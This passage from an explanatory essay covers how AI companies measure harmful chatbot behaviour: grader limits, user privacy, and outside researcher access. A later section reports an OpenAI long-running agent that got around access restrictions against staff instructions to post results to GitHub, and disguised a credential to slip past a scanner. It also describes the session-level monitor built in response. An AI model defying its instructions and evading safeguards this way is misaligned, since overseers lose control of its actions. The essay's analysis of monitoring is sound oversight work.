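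Even a perfect forecast would miss harm that builds up over many individually acceptable replies, because the grader labels only the newest one. The average rates also don't show whether bad replies cluster in a few conversations, though OpenAI could report that separately. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still needs tests designed to provoke rare failures.

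### Privacy and outside researchers

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their doctor, so any search of their conversations intrudes on their privacy. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed names and other identifying details. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. These protections are sensible, but they make the sample less complete. A user who believes intelligence agencies are watching him seems especially likely to turn off data sharing.

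Anthropic's proposal to study users over time would make the privacy problem harder. To notice that someone is becoming dependent or delusional, a company has to connect weeks of that person's conversations, and the result amounts to a psychiatric file that the user never asked for. A leak or a court order could expose it. As a compromise, a company could recruit volunteers who let software track their conversations for a few months and answer questionnaires about sleep, work and friends. Volunteers wouldn't be typical users, but the questionnaires would cover parts of their lives that chat logs don't.

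The companies decide what to search for and which results to publish. Outsiders have good reason to want access to the data, because a company that finds an alarming failure rate may be sued over it. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use public data instead. They replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

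That makes WildChat useful for rough comparisons between companies. It is probably a poor source for these failures, because people who know strangers will read their messages have less reason to confide in a chatbot. It also predates the long GPT-4o conversations of 2025.

Outside researchers might not need to see the conversations. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave to Claude, so another company could run the same search on its own chatbot's conversations. An independent group could also decide what to search for by writing its own instructions. OpenAI or Anthropic, which would still control the data, could run them on a random sample and share only the counts. To check the classifier's accuracy, a few approved researchers could read conversations from users who had consented.

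### A parallel in long-running agents

OpenAI has since had a problem with long runs of an agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running programs. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an OpenAI model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access and saw behaviour that its existing tests had not captured.

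In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when restrictions on outside access blocked them. This model spent about an hour looking for a way around the restrictions, found one, and posted the results to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so it disguised the credential to keep the scanner from recognising it.

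OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, where it had found the model weak. It also built a monitor that checks the whole session, not just the latest action, and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged the misses to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. OpenAI gives no counts for the replay, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

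As in the chatbot failures, the behaviour appeared only over a long session, and individual steps could look acceptable when the sequence as a whole was not. The model's difficulty retaining instructions also resembles one proposed explanation for weakened safeguards, though the cause may be different in an agent.

The differences matter more for judging iterative deployment. OpenAI found these problems itself, among a small group of users, and stopped before wider release. This was much closer to the gradual approach it described in 2023 than its handling of GPT-4o was. Other people did see the GitHub post and use its idea before OpenAI took it down, but nobody was hurt.

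The problem was also easier to notice because the agent's task was technical, no distressed person was involved, and an engineer could check whether the agent had posted to the wrong website. In a delusional spiral, part of the harm is what the user has come to believe, and the only person who sees the whole conversation is the one being misled. OpenAI's monitor leaves the final decision to the user, who can continue if the alarm was false. That works for an engineer supervising an agent, but if a monitor had paused Allan Brooks's conversation in its second week and asked him whether to go on, he would probably have said yes.
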